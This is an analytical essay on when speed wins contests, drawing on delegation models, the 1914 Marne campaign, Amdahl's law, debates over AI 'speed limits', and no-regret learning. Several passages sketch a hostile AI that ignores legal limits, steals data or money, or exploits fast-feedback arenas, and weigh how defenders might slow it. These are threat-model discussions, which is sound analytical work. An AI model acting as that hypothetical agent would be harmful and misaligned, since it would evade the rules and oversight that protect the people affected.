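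Delegating decisions works better than leaving them to headquarters when the need for coordination is small enough. It also works better, however large that need is, if managers are only mildly biased, giving their own division a weight of at most 17 for every 11 they give the other. Deciding at headquarters works better when the bias and the need for coordination are both large. This supports armies' emphasis on trust and shared purpose, which reduce the bias.

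Neither model accounts for delay. In the second, headquarters loses information because managers exaggerate, but not because their reports are hours old. Adding delay would strengthen the case for delegation in a fast-moving fight. However, *Organizing to adapt and compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) shows that a central office can sometimes adapt better to local conditions even when local managers know more and hardly disagree with it. A good response may need several divisions to change at once, and a manager acting alone may not dare to start.

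### The German right wing in 1914

In August 1914, three German armies were supposed to swing through Belgium and northern France as one connected front. Sonnenberger points out that this operation differed from the 1870 campaign because it had a tight timetable and each army depended on its neighbours' positions. He finds no evidence that German officers discussed what this meant for delegation. Their regulations still excused commanders from reporting during a battle, and their communications were too slow and carried too little information.

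The chief of staff was now Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, who tried to lead by short directives as his uncle had. According to *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik*, his operations department had twelve officers to deal with eight armies on two fronts. He put Alexander von Kluck, the aggressive commander of First Army, under Karl von Bülow, the methodical commander of Second Army, rather than set up a separate headquarters to run the right wing. Alonso and colleagues consider an arrangement like this, in which one division decides for both, and find it worse than letting the two managers decide in turn.

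On 2 September the supreme command ordered First Army to follow Second Army and protect its flank. Kluck was already ahead of Bülow and thought that waiting would let the French escape, so he pressed on across the Marne. He could defend this as the kind of departure from orders that his training encouraged. When a French army then attacked his right flank, he moved troops to meet it. This also made sense locally, but it widened the gap between him and Bülow. On the evening of 8 September, Bülow learned that the French had broken through part of his line. Without consulting Kluck, he ordered three corps to fall back 15 to 20 kilometres, and the German offensive was soon over.

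Under Dessein and Santos's formula, both generals should have stayed close to the plan, because their actions had to fit together and few messages were getting through. But central control over the same telegraph lines would also have worked badly, since Moltke would have been giving orders based on old reports. A headquarters near the front, with no army of its own to favour, might have done better than either. It's also unclear how much was at stake. HistoryNet reports that Moltke's chief of operations, Gerhard Tappen, later conceded that even a victory by Kluck outside Paris would not have decided the war.

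### Copies of one AI model

Kluck and Bülow differed in temperament, and two copies of the same commander might have done better. Many copies of one AI model would come close to this. If they really had the same goal, they would probably exaggerate less to one another, which would remove the problem that Alonso and colleagues study.

Copies would still face the problem in Dessein and Santos's model. The workers in that model share a goal and know how the others would respond to any given situation, but they have to compromise because they don't know what situation the others are in. A copy facing the French on the Marne could work out what another copy would do if attacked, but not whether that copy had been attacked. Software may be able to share its observations much faster than officers could in 1914, which would help a great deal while the connection held.

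Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten commanders has a 10% chance of falling for a deception. If their errors are independent, all ten avoid it only 35% of the time, but at least one avoids it almost every time. If they are identical and see the same evidence, both figures are 90%. Identical commanders are therefore better for a river crossing that fails if any one of them makes a mistake, and worse for a search in which one success is enough. They are also worse at checking each other's work, and an enemy who finds a trick that fools one of them can use it on the rest.

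## How delays and the pace of the environment limit the value of speed

Delegation helped the company at the river crossing much less when the movement itself took two days. Those two days are lead time, the delay between deciding on an action and its taking effect. Competitors who think faster still have to wait while troops march, concrete sets or a court finds a free date. The value of their speed depends on how long they wait and what changes in the meantime.

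### Following a moving target

Suppose a target moves along a line, and a competitor does better the closer it aims to the target's current position. The target could be the demand for a product, or the place where an army needs supplies. It drifts at random, with no tendency to go either way. Let s be the variance the drift adds each day, which is the average squared distance the target moves in that time. Random steps partly cancel out, so after d days the average squared distance from the starting point is s × d. With s = 1, the target is typically about one unit away after a day, but only about ten units away after a hundred days.

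The best guess about such a target is that it is still where someone last saw it. Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, study this kind of drift, called a Wiener process. They credit Yates and Kaul with a simple example in which the expected squared error of the guess equals the age of the information it is based on.

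Now let the competitor act on information that is t days old and revise its aim every T days. Just after a revision its information is t days old, and just before the next one it is t + T days old. The average age is therefore t + T/2, which gives

average squared error = s(t + T/2)

With s = 1, a fast agent that gets day-old information and revises daily (t = T = 1) scores 1.5. An institution that gets month-old information and revises monthly (t = T = 30) scores 45, thirty times worse.

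The institution can improve its score without working faster. Sun and colleagues prove that an observer who can see the target should send an update when the target has moved a certain distance, not at fixed intervals. If the institution revises whenever the target has moved about 5.5 units, it still revises every 30 days on average, but its error falls from 45 to 35. Most of the remaining error comes from the institution's use of month-old information. In Sun and colleagues' model, sending a new report while the previous one is still on its way is also a mistake, because the new one goes stale in the queue.

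### Lead time and trends

Suppose that any action takes 60 days to have an effect, perhaps because someone has to build a warehouse. By the time either side's action takes effect, the information behind it is 60 days older. The fast agent's error rises to 61.5 and the institution's to 105, so the thirty-fold advantage shrinks to 1.7-fold.

The gap between the two scores is still 43.5. If each side's losses grow with its own squared error, the fast agent saves as much as before. But if the prize goes to whoever lands closer to the target, the lead time cuts the fast agent's win rate from nearly 90% to about 63%.

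Suppose the target also has a steady trend of 0.5 units a day in addition to its random drift, and only the institution forecasts it. The institution corrects for the trend, so its scores don't change, while the fast agent always aims at the target's earlier position.

| Situation | Fast agent | Slow institution |
|---|---|---|
| Random drift only | 1.5 | 45 |
| Random drift, 60-day lead time | 61.5 | 105 |
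| Trend that only the institution forecasts | 2.1 | 45 |
| The same trend, 60-day lead time | about 1,007 | 105 |

Without a lead time, the target moves less than one unit along its trend before the fast agent catches up, so ignoring the trend adds almost no error. With a lead time of 60 days, the trend carries the target about 31 units past the point the agent aimed at, and squaring that distance makes the error very large. The institution does better than the fast agent once the lead time exceeds about 12 days. At 60 days, even a trend of 0.11 units a day would be enough for the institution to do better.

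This may overstate the power of foresight, because a steady trend is easy to spot. With about 87 days of its own records, the fast agent could fit a straight line to them and beat the institution, even with the 60-day lead time. The institution's advantage lasts only while it knows something that those records don't yet contain, such as a law that will change demand next spring. Fitting a line is itself a simple form of forecasting, so the model is evidence only against speed without forecasting, in a contest with long lead times.

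### What the model leaves out

Most importantly, the model omits an opponent that evades. The model's target moves without regard to anyone's aim, whereas an enemy army moves where its opponent isn't. Being late against such an opponent does more harm than the formula implies, and a 60-day preparation gives the opponent 60 days to notice it.

The model also assumes that both sides see the target correctly. If the fast agent consistently misjudges the target's position by 7 units, its squared error rises by 49 to 50.5, which is worse than the institution's 45. The American commanders at Manila similarly misjudged the range of the Japanese Zero. The model attaches no penalty to revising either, but a real army that changes direction daily wears out its troops.

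Many targets don't drift indefinitely. *Optimal Sampling under Cost for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process*, a 2024 paper that extends this line of work, cites an earlier study of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random drift that is continually pulled back towards an average. Suppose the pull removes half of any deviation every ten days. A competitor that knows the average but ignores the news then has an error of about 7.2. Without a lead time, the fast agent's error is only about 1.3. With the 60-day lead time, both sides have an error of 7.2, and speed gives no advantage because any deviation they saw has faded by the time they can act on it.

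### Speeding up only the thinking

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described a limit that also applies to the whole decision cycle. Many of his colleagues hoped to build much faster computers by linking processors together. *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* replied that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. Engineers might halve that share in a special-purpose machine, but the remaining housekeeping would still limit the total speedup to five to seven times, however many processors they added.

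Amdahl made the point in words. The encyclopaedia entry *Amdahl's law* gives the formula that now carries his name, and it works for any process in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't. If thinking takes up a share p of the decision cycle, and a competitor learns to think k times faster, then

speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

| Share of the cycle spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
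|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22-fold | 1.25-fold |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.9-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 91-fold |

If thinking takes up only 20% of the cycle, a competitor gets nearly all the possible benefit by making it ten times faster. Even if thinking starts at 90% of the cycle, making it a thousand times faster reduces it to less than 1% of the new, shorter cycle. After that, the competitor must wait less to gain noticeably more speed. For the ministry with the tank factory, instant approval would speed up the whole process by only about 4%.

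The formula assumes that the competitor does the same amount of thinking as before. Computer scientists later objected that people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem. Likewise, if a ten-day cycle includes two days of thinking, an agent that thinks 1,000 times faster could fit 2,000 days' worth of thought into those two days. The cycle would still take ten days, but the decision might be much better. The agent would be using its speed to gain something closer to foresight, and the benefit would depend on how predictable the situation is.

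### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks how quickly a very capable AI could change the world. He has an interest in the answer as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He borrows from economics the idea that adding one input helps little when another is scarce, as when an air force that has run out of planes hires more pilots.

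He lists five things that could limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful. Cells, hardware and people answering messages all take time to respond. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too little experimental data to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much further ahead. The other two limits are what human laws and habits allow and what the laws of physics allow.

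Amodei describes a well-behaved system that would respect legal limits. A hostile system might ignore the rules on clinical trials, but its cell cultures would grow no faster. Human-imposed restrictions therefore offer weaker protection than the rest of his list implies.

He guesses that such systems could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take a minimum amount of time and researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the waits that AI can neither shorten nor overlap take up at most a tenth of the time biological research takes today.

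Amodei's best support for a share that low is the history of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune mechanism behind it since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of that delay seems to have come from nobody having the idea. But he chose cases in which a discovery came surprisingly late, so we can't infer from them what share of biology's time is spent waiting for experiments in general.

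In a forum discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objects that Amodei considers AIs that are faster than people but not ones that are also radically smarter. Amodei addresses this in a footnote. He expects AI to help build smarter AI, but thinks the same outside limits will reduce how much the extra intelligence achieves.

### How soon feedback comes

The time a competitor must wait to learn the effect of an action differs enormously between arenas. Amodei gives durations for biology and for the approval of the COVID vaccines. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives several of the others. The figure for software comes from Cotra and Narayanan's conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), in which Narayanan describes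 a contest between automated hacking systems that the US defence research agency DARPA held about a decade ago.

| Arena | What the competitor waits for | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Software | An automated system to defend itself | Seconds, where human defenders would take days or weeks |
| Persuasion | A person to say whether they now believe a claim | One conversation |
| Logistics | A truck to get a free delivery bay | Sometimes hours |
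| Biology | Cell cultures, animal experiments, human experiments | Days or weeks, months, often years |
| Regulation | Approval of the COVID mRNA vaccines | Nine months, much faster than usual |
| Manufacturing | Factories to benefit fully from electric power | Nearly 40 years |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The 40 years for manufacturing cover many rounds of trial and error, in which owners rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. But a manager who changes one step on a working line may see the result the same day. Small changes therefore show results much sooner in manufacturing than in law, where even a minor amendment has to wait for a legislature or a court and may then take years to have a visible effect.

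Quick feedback can also measure the wrong outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise tests of AI persuasion in which people merely say what they believe at the end of a chat, or give up a small bonus. An agent could quickly get better at producing these responses but learn little about whether the same people would do something dangerous or costly a month later.

### The case for speed limits, and replies to it

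Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast developers can turn a clever method into a useful application. Their main example compares AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars, which also learn from their own experience. AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve, as better cars could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. Because a driving error can kill someone, developers could extend each round of testing only a little beyond the last.

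They add that organisations rely on unwritten knowledge, much of which an AI would have to learn separately in each industry or even each firm. Societies won't let anyone run unlimited experiments on drugs or economic policy, because these experiments use real people. They also claim that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas. Where people do need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep control of the whole system.

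That last claim is more convincing for work than for conflict. A surgeon doesn't need to outpace anyone, but in a contest the value of speed depends on what the opponent can do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly exclude military AI, so their analysis has limited relevance to many of the contests where speed would matter most.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The paper argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked mainly at the most cautious. For example, hospitals are slow to install official prediction tools, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. The argument seems right for a contest, where the caution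 of most competitors does little to protect them from one reckless rival.

The group also points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If AI needs decades, it must be learning inefficiently from its data, and that could improve. This reply exposes a gap in the argument from Amdahl's law. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of testing and each takes three months. Faster thinking leaves the total at five years or a little less, but a learner that needs only five rounds finishes in fifteen months, even though each round still takes three months.

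Passing a driving test doesn't show how rarely a teenager will crash over the next million miles. Part of the delay with self-driving cars was the time it took to measure how rarely they crash, and better learning wouldn't remove that part. An aggressor that doesn't mind hurting people could skip this wait, but only if it could withstand a failure that might expose it.

The two camps later wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025). The forecasters still expected AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating rapidly around when AIs automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected gradual change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that self-improving AI wouldn't change their view, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. Amodei makes a similar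 point but concludes that decades of progress could fit into a few years. They seem to disagree about how large the fixed part of the cycle is, and how far intelligence can get around it.

Slow early effects don't show whether delays will keep limiting the value of speed. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack author oliviahelens accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. If the delays come mostly from organisations getting used to new tools, they could shrink as the tools get better at fitting into existing work. Delays from biology or construction would shrink much less.

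In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the scope of their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had discussed whether AI really is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They write that they expect the labour market to change slowly because adoption is slow, but that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Against attackers they rely on defenders having similar tools and on making society more resilient. The delays they describe would therefore slow a company trying to sell AI to hospitals far more than someone trying to break into a hospital's computers.

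### Choosing fast arenas, working in parallel and simulating

A fast agent might avoid slow arenas altogether. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, makes a version of this argument in her conversation with Narayanan. Replacing every worker takes a long time because the most conservative adopters slow it down, but she is asking where the first explosive consequences could occur, and one suitable arena would be enough for that. Harmful uses also don't need approval from regulators or customers.

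Speed helps if the agent can get what it wants in an environment that responds quickly. An agent that wants to steal data or disable a website can do everything in software. If it wants a factory, it may steal the money in seconds, but construction will still take years. Biological attacks are in between, since Narayanan and Kapoor note that an attacker with good information would still have to obtain materials and equipment, and would need practical skill that is hard to put in writing.

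Defenders can also slow down a fast environment. Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that stop trading when prices move too far. Similarly, a bank can hold large transfers for a day. Both rules add a lead time, which in the tracking model shrank a thirty-fold advantage to 1.7-fold. But the rule has to be in place before the attack, so a slow institution that relies on it still needs some foresight.

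Running attempts in parallel saves time when they don't depend on one another. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in fifty, and making all fifty at once takes only as long as making one. Amodei thinks many biological discoveries are independent enough for this. But if each attempt also has a 5% chance of alerting an opponent, the opponent has a 92% chance of noticing at least one of the fifty.

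Parallel preparation can also make up for a lack of foresight. The fast agent with a 60-day lead time and no trend had an error of 61.5. If it starts ten preparations at once, aimed at points three units apart, and after 60 days uses whichever is closest to the target, its error falls to a little under 4. The institution could make the same ten preparations, but it would choose among them using month-old information, and its error would still be about 47. Speed regains most of its value here, but nine preparations are wasted each time. A rich competitor could afford that waste for warehouses or software, but could hardly afford it for armies.

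Simulation could remove the wait entirely, as it did for AlphaZero, which could learn by playing against itself because the rules of chess are known exactly. Nobody can specify how a parliament or a market behaves that exactly. Narayanan accepts that convincing simulations would be strong evidence against his view, as would AI systems that learned to handle messier real tasks by training on games and other simulated ones. Cotra worries that AI companies could train systems almost entirely in simulation, and that these systems would then enter the real world with abilities nobody had prepared for.

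An agent that simulates uses a model to predict the effects of its actions. If the model is wrong, the agent can run a million simulated campaigns in an afternoon and learn to win under conditions that won't occur. Simulation therefore helps a fast agent only as far as the agent can already forecast, so it can't replace forecasting.

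## Adapting to an opponent without predicting it: no-regret learning

The tracking model left out opponents who fight back. A competitor that can't forecast such an opponent's moves may still learn from results which of its own options work. Computer scientists study this as online learning, in which a learner repeatedly acts, sees the result and adjusts. Some theorems in this field guarantee that the learner will do well against any opponent, even without forecasting its moves. Others show how badly an opponent with a plan can beat such a learner.

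### Three days of Hedge

Suppose a supply officer sends a convoy down one of three roads each day, and the enemy ambushes one of the three. Each evening she learns which road was ambushed and assigns it a loss of 1 and the other two a loss of 0. Her regret is the total loss on the roads she chose minus the total loss she would have had by using the best single road every day. Her method is "no-regret" if her average regret per day shrinks towards zero over time, even if her total regret keeps growing.

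The standard method is Hedge, or multiplicative weights, which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out in six lines. Hedge starts each option with a weight of 1. Each round, it picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Once the losses are known, it multiplies each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the learning rate η determines how strongly the weights respond to losses. In the table, η is 0.69, so an ambush halves a road's weight.

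| Day | Chance of taking A, B, C | Ambush on | Expected loss | New weights of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | A | 0.33 | 0.5, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 20%, 40%, 40% | B | 0.40 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| 3 | 25%, 25%, 50% | C | 0.50 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

This enemy always ambushes one of the roads she is most likely to use. Her expected losses add up to 1.23. Taking the same road every time would have lost 1, whichever road it was, so her regret is 0.23. The weights are then equal again because the roads have identical records.

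The general guarantee covers any losses between 0 and 1. As de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) show in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, a learner with N options that knows the number of rounds T in advance can set η to √(8 ln N / T), and then

regret ≤ √((T ln N) / 2)

For ten options, the bound is about 10.7 after 100 rounds and 33.9 after 1,000, or 0.107 and 0.034 per round. It grows slowly with the number of options. Even with 1,000 of them, it is only 18.6 after 100 rounds. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a bound twice as large, then leaves the tighter one as an exercise.

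### Why no forecast is needed

The proof compares the sum of all the weights with the weight of the best option. The sum starts at N. In a round in which Hedge has an expected loss of h, the sum shrinks to at most e^(−ηh + η²/8) times its previous value. If Hedge's expected losses total H, the sum after T rounds is therefore at most N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8). The best option, with a total loss of L, has a weight of e^(−ηL), and one weight can't exceed the sum of them all. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

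H − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The term (ln N)/η comes from starting with no information, and it shrinks as the learner reacts more strongly to results. The term ηT/8 comes from overreacting to individual results. The recommended η makes the two terms equal.

This argument doesn't depend on how the enemy chooses, so the guarantee holds for every sequence of losses. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) states that no other algorithm can improve on its rate of growth. The random choice is essential, however, because the enemy may know the officer's exact probabilities but not which road she will draw tomorrow.

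A learner that always takes the option with the best record so far, a method called "follow the leader", has no such protection. De Rooij and colleagues give an example with two options. One loses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other loses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Because the learner switches completely to the new leader after each result, it picks the option about to lose in every round after the first. A learner that stayed with either option would lose only about half the time.

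### More rounds a day, and results that arrive late

Suppose a contest with ten options lasts 100 days. A learner that plays once a day can guarantee a regret of at most 0.107 a round, and one that plays ten times a day can guarantee at most 0.034. Speed helps here because each extra round gives the learner another result to learn from.

Now suppose that results arrive late. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, build on a simple method for a fixed delay of d rounds. The learner runs d + 1 separate copies of its algorithm in rotation, so each copy has the result of its last move before its next turn. But each copy then learns from only a fraction of the rounds. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most f(T) after T rounds, the rotating version has at most

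(d + 1) × f(T / (d + 1))

For Hedge, this comes to √((d + 1) T ln N / 2). The table gives the resulting regret per round for the 100-day contest.

| Results arrive | 1 round a day | 10 rounds a day | 100 rounds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each round | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| Ten days later | 0.356 | 0.341 | 0.339 |

With a ten-day delay, playing a hundred times a day instead of once barely helps. The learner makes a thousand moves before it sees the result of the first, so most of the extra moves repeat guesses it can't yet correct. Even a learner that sees the losses of all its options can't improve on this in the worst case, because the opponent can hold the losses steady for d + 1 rounds, where d is the delay in rounds, and change them just as the first result arrives.

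Joulani and colleagues also find that delay does more harm in a hostile environment than in a random one. Delay multiplies the regret against an adversary, but if the losses come from a fixed random process, it only adds an amount that matters less as the contest goes on. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) later addresses games in which rewards arrive several rounds late. Learners can make up for the late feedback by forecasting, although no-regret learning was supposed to make forecasting unnecessary.

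### Opponents who respond

The officer's regret compares her losses with what she would have lost by taking the best single road every day against the same ambushes. But if she had taken road B every day, the enemy would have moved its ambushes there. An opponent whose moves depend on what the learner did earlier is called an adaptive adversary. Hedge's guarantee still holds against such an opponent, but it means much less because the comparison leaves out how the opponent would have responded to different choices.

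Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can even get low regret by provoking its opponent. If some action makes the opponent ruin every option in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating it will do no worse than any alternative. It is only "learning how to make its competitors look bad". They propose measuring policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by playing one option from the start, with the opponent responding to that:

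policy regret = expected value of Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Here f_t is the loss in round t, which can depend on all the learner's moves so far (x₁ to x_t), and y is the single option it might have played in every round.

They then prove that if the opponent never forgets, no learner can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A learner with ten options must open with at least one of them at least 10% of the time, and the opponent makes that option a trigger. If the learner opens with it, the learner loses 1 in every later round whatever it plays. Otherwise it never loses anything. Over 1,000 rounds the learner loses about 100 on average, but it would have lost nothing by always playing another option. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after the trigger all ten options are equally bad. Faster reactions can't help, since the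 learner makes its mistake before it has any feedback. MacArthur's advance into North Korea, which brought China into the war, was roughly this kind of move.

An opponent with a limited memory is much easier to learn against. If its behaviour depends only on the learner's last m moves, the learner can play the same option for a batch of more than m rounds and treat the average loss as a single result. After the first m rounds, moves from before the batch no longer affect the opponent, so the rest of the batch shows how it responds to that option. The learner therefore has to change options less often to learn how the opponent responds to each one.

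Arora and colleagues prove this for "bandit" learners, which receive only the result of the option they chose, as an officer usually would if no one watched the other roads. With ten options and an opponent that remembers one move, the main term of their bound is about 0.11 a round after a million rounds. After a thousand rounds it exceeds 1 a round and so guarantees nothing. To guarantee ordinary regret of 0.11 a round, the bandit algorithm they start from needs about 14,000 rounds, and Hedge, which uses the results of every option, needs about 100. These are worst-case guarantees, and a learner may do far better in practice. But few military or political contests last for thousands of comparable rounds.

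Results on switching costs show that part of this slowness is unavoidable. A learner penalized for every change of option is in effect facing an opponent that remembers one move. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proves that a bandit learner's regret must grow roughly as T^(2/3) rather than √T under such a penalty. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains that such a learner must switch between options to find out which is better, and each switch adds to its losses. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has since established the exact rate, (T / log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of options, with an algorithm that gives more weight to what it observes just before and after a switch. Gan also notes that learners that see the result of every option can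 keep the √T rate despite switching costs, so good scouting can spare an army a lot of trial and error.

### When the two kinds of regret disagree

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that a learner sometimes can't have both low policy regret and low ordinary regret. In the paper's example, the learner receives ½ for repeating the option it played in its last two moves, 1 for switching after two identical moves, and nothing if its last two moves differed.

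Playing A every round earns ½ per round, and no strategy does better on average. Yet its ordinary regret is also ½ per round, because at every point a switch to B would have earned 1. A learner that alternates between A and B earns nothing and has no ordinary regret. In the original example, repeating the cycle A, A, B, B also earns ½ per round and does well by both measures. Reducing the reward for a switch from 1 to 0.9 closes this loophole.

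The conflict disappears if both sides use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning ones that change their behaviour only slightly when the other side's last few moves change. Hedge is one example. This result covers opponents who pursue their own interests in a similarly gradual way, but not an opponent who waits for a trigger and then changes behaviour abruptly.

In all these models, the learner faces the same options in every round. In a Markov game, moves also change the situation, as when capturing a bridge opens up new routes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, find that learning is much harder in these games. Even if the opponent has a short memory and always responds to the same strategies in the same way, the learner may have to try almost every strategy. With two actions, ten possible situations and five moves per game, there are 2⁵⁰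 simple strategies, or about a quadrillion. Learning becomes feasible if the opponent is also consistent, meaning that it responds similarly to similar strategies. Policy regret can then grow as slowly as √T.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to players who see only part of the situation, and proves that √T is the best possible growth rate for regret. The opponent's memory must be bounded or fade quickly, and its responses must vary smoothly. The learner's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden situation within a few moves. The algorithm needs no forecast at the outset, but it relies on learning to predict its opponent. It estimates how the world works and how the opponent responds, then commits to one strategy for a while and drops it early if the data contradict the estimate.

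### How a planner exploits a learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies the learner's opponent, a planner who knows that the learner favours whichever option has the best total payoff so far, as Hedge does. The two play the game below, where each cell gives the planner's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
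|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the planner had to announce a fixed mix of Top and Bottom before the learner chose its best reply, the planner could earn at most 0 a round. Economists call this maximum the game's Stackelberg value. But suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the planner plays Top for the first 500. The learner settles on Left, and the planner earns almost nothing. The planner then switches to Bottom for the remaining 500. Left starts to lose, which erases its tiny lead, and the learner moves to Right, which has a running total of 0.

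Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but it lost 500 in the first half, so its total doesn't get back to 0 until the last round. The learner therefore stays with Right, and the planner earns 2 a round. As the game gets longer, the losses around each changeover become negligible, and the planner's average over the whole game approaches 1 a round.

The learner has almost no regret, because no single option would have earned it more than about 0 over the whole game. It revised its weights 1,000 times and the planner changed its move only once, but the planner won because it knew the learner's rule and accepted 500 unprofitable rounds to set up the rest. A learner that counted only the last fifty rounds would have escaped this trap, although a planner that knew about the shorter memory might have set a different one.

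Swap regret is a stricter standard that closes the gap. It measures, for each option separately, how much the learner would have gained by playing the best alternative every time it played that option. Replacing Right with Middle would have gained the learner nearly 500, so its swap regret is large. Deng and colleagues prove that a planner cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. The same limit applies if the learner has only two options, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. This limit does not make the contest even, since under mild conditions a planner can get very close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. That value is at least as much as the planner would get in any Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

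Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, examine pure conflict more closely, using penalty kicks as an illustration. A goalkeeper leans towards the side that would have served him best so far, and the kicker knows his rule. She can profit from his adjustments by alternating her strategy, but over T kicks her total gain above the fair value of the game can grow only about as fast as √T, so her average advantage per kick shrinks. Errors in the goalkeeper's information often fail to protect him from being steered in this way, and under fairly broad conditions the kicker can still gain at the √T rate.

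These limits on exploitation are reassuring for a dogfight, where one pilot's gain is the other's loss. But in a war or negotiation both sides can lose at once, and a planner may be able to gain at a steady rate for as long as it lasts.

The planner has difficulties too, because it must know the learner's payoffs and, to beat the Stackelberg value, something about the learner's rule. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that finding the best plan can be computationally intractable, though a plan doesn't need to be the best to work, and the one in the table is very simple. A learner can also make itself harder to predict. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes one that gives up some performance now, within a regret budget it sets itself, to counter a planner's probing.

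### Ruin and weak benchmarks

The officer can recover from losing convoys while Hedge learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most regret guarantees "assume that all mistakes are recoverable" and depend on trying more or less everything. For problems where some mistakes are permanent, the researchers measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of the chances in each round. With a 1% risk per round, a learner has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. If it plays ten times as often at the same risk per round, its chance of surviving the same period falls to about 1 in 23,000. Playing faster therefore lowers the learner's chance of survival unless it can cut the risk of each move at least in proportion.

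A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), explains how much stricter this standard is. Total regret must shrink towards zero as contests get longer, whereas in ordinary problems it only has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either consult a mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the learner can safely ask less and less often, but it still relies on a mentor who already knows which moves are fatal.

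A method can also have low regret and still do badly if every option is bad. In the example that defeats "follow the leader", each option loses about half the time. Hedge would lose at about that rate too and have little regret, while anyone who noticed that the losses alternate could avoid nearly all of them. Hedge is also limited to the options it is given. If all three of the officer's roads lead through the same valley, it will find the least bad road, but it can't add the option of sending the supplies by air.

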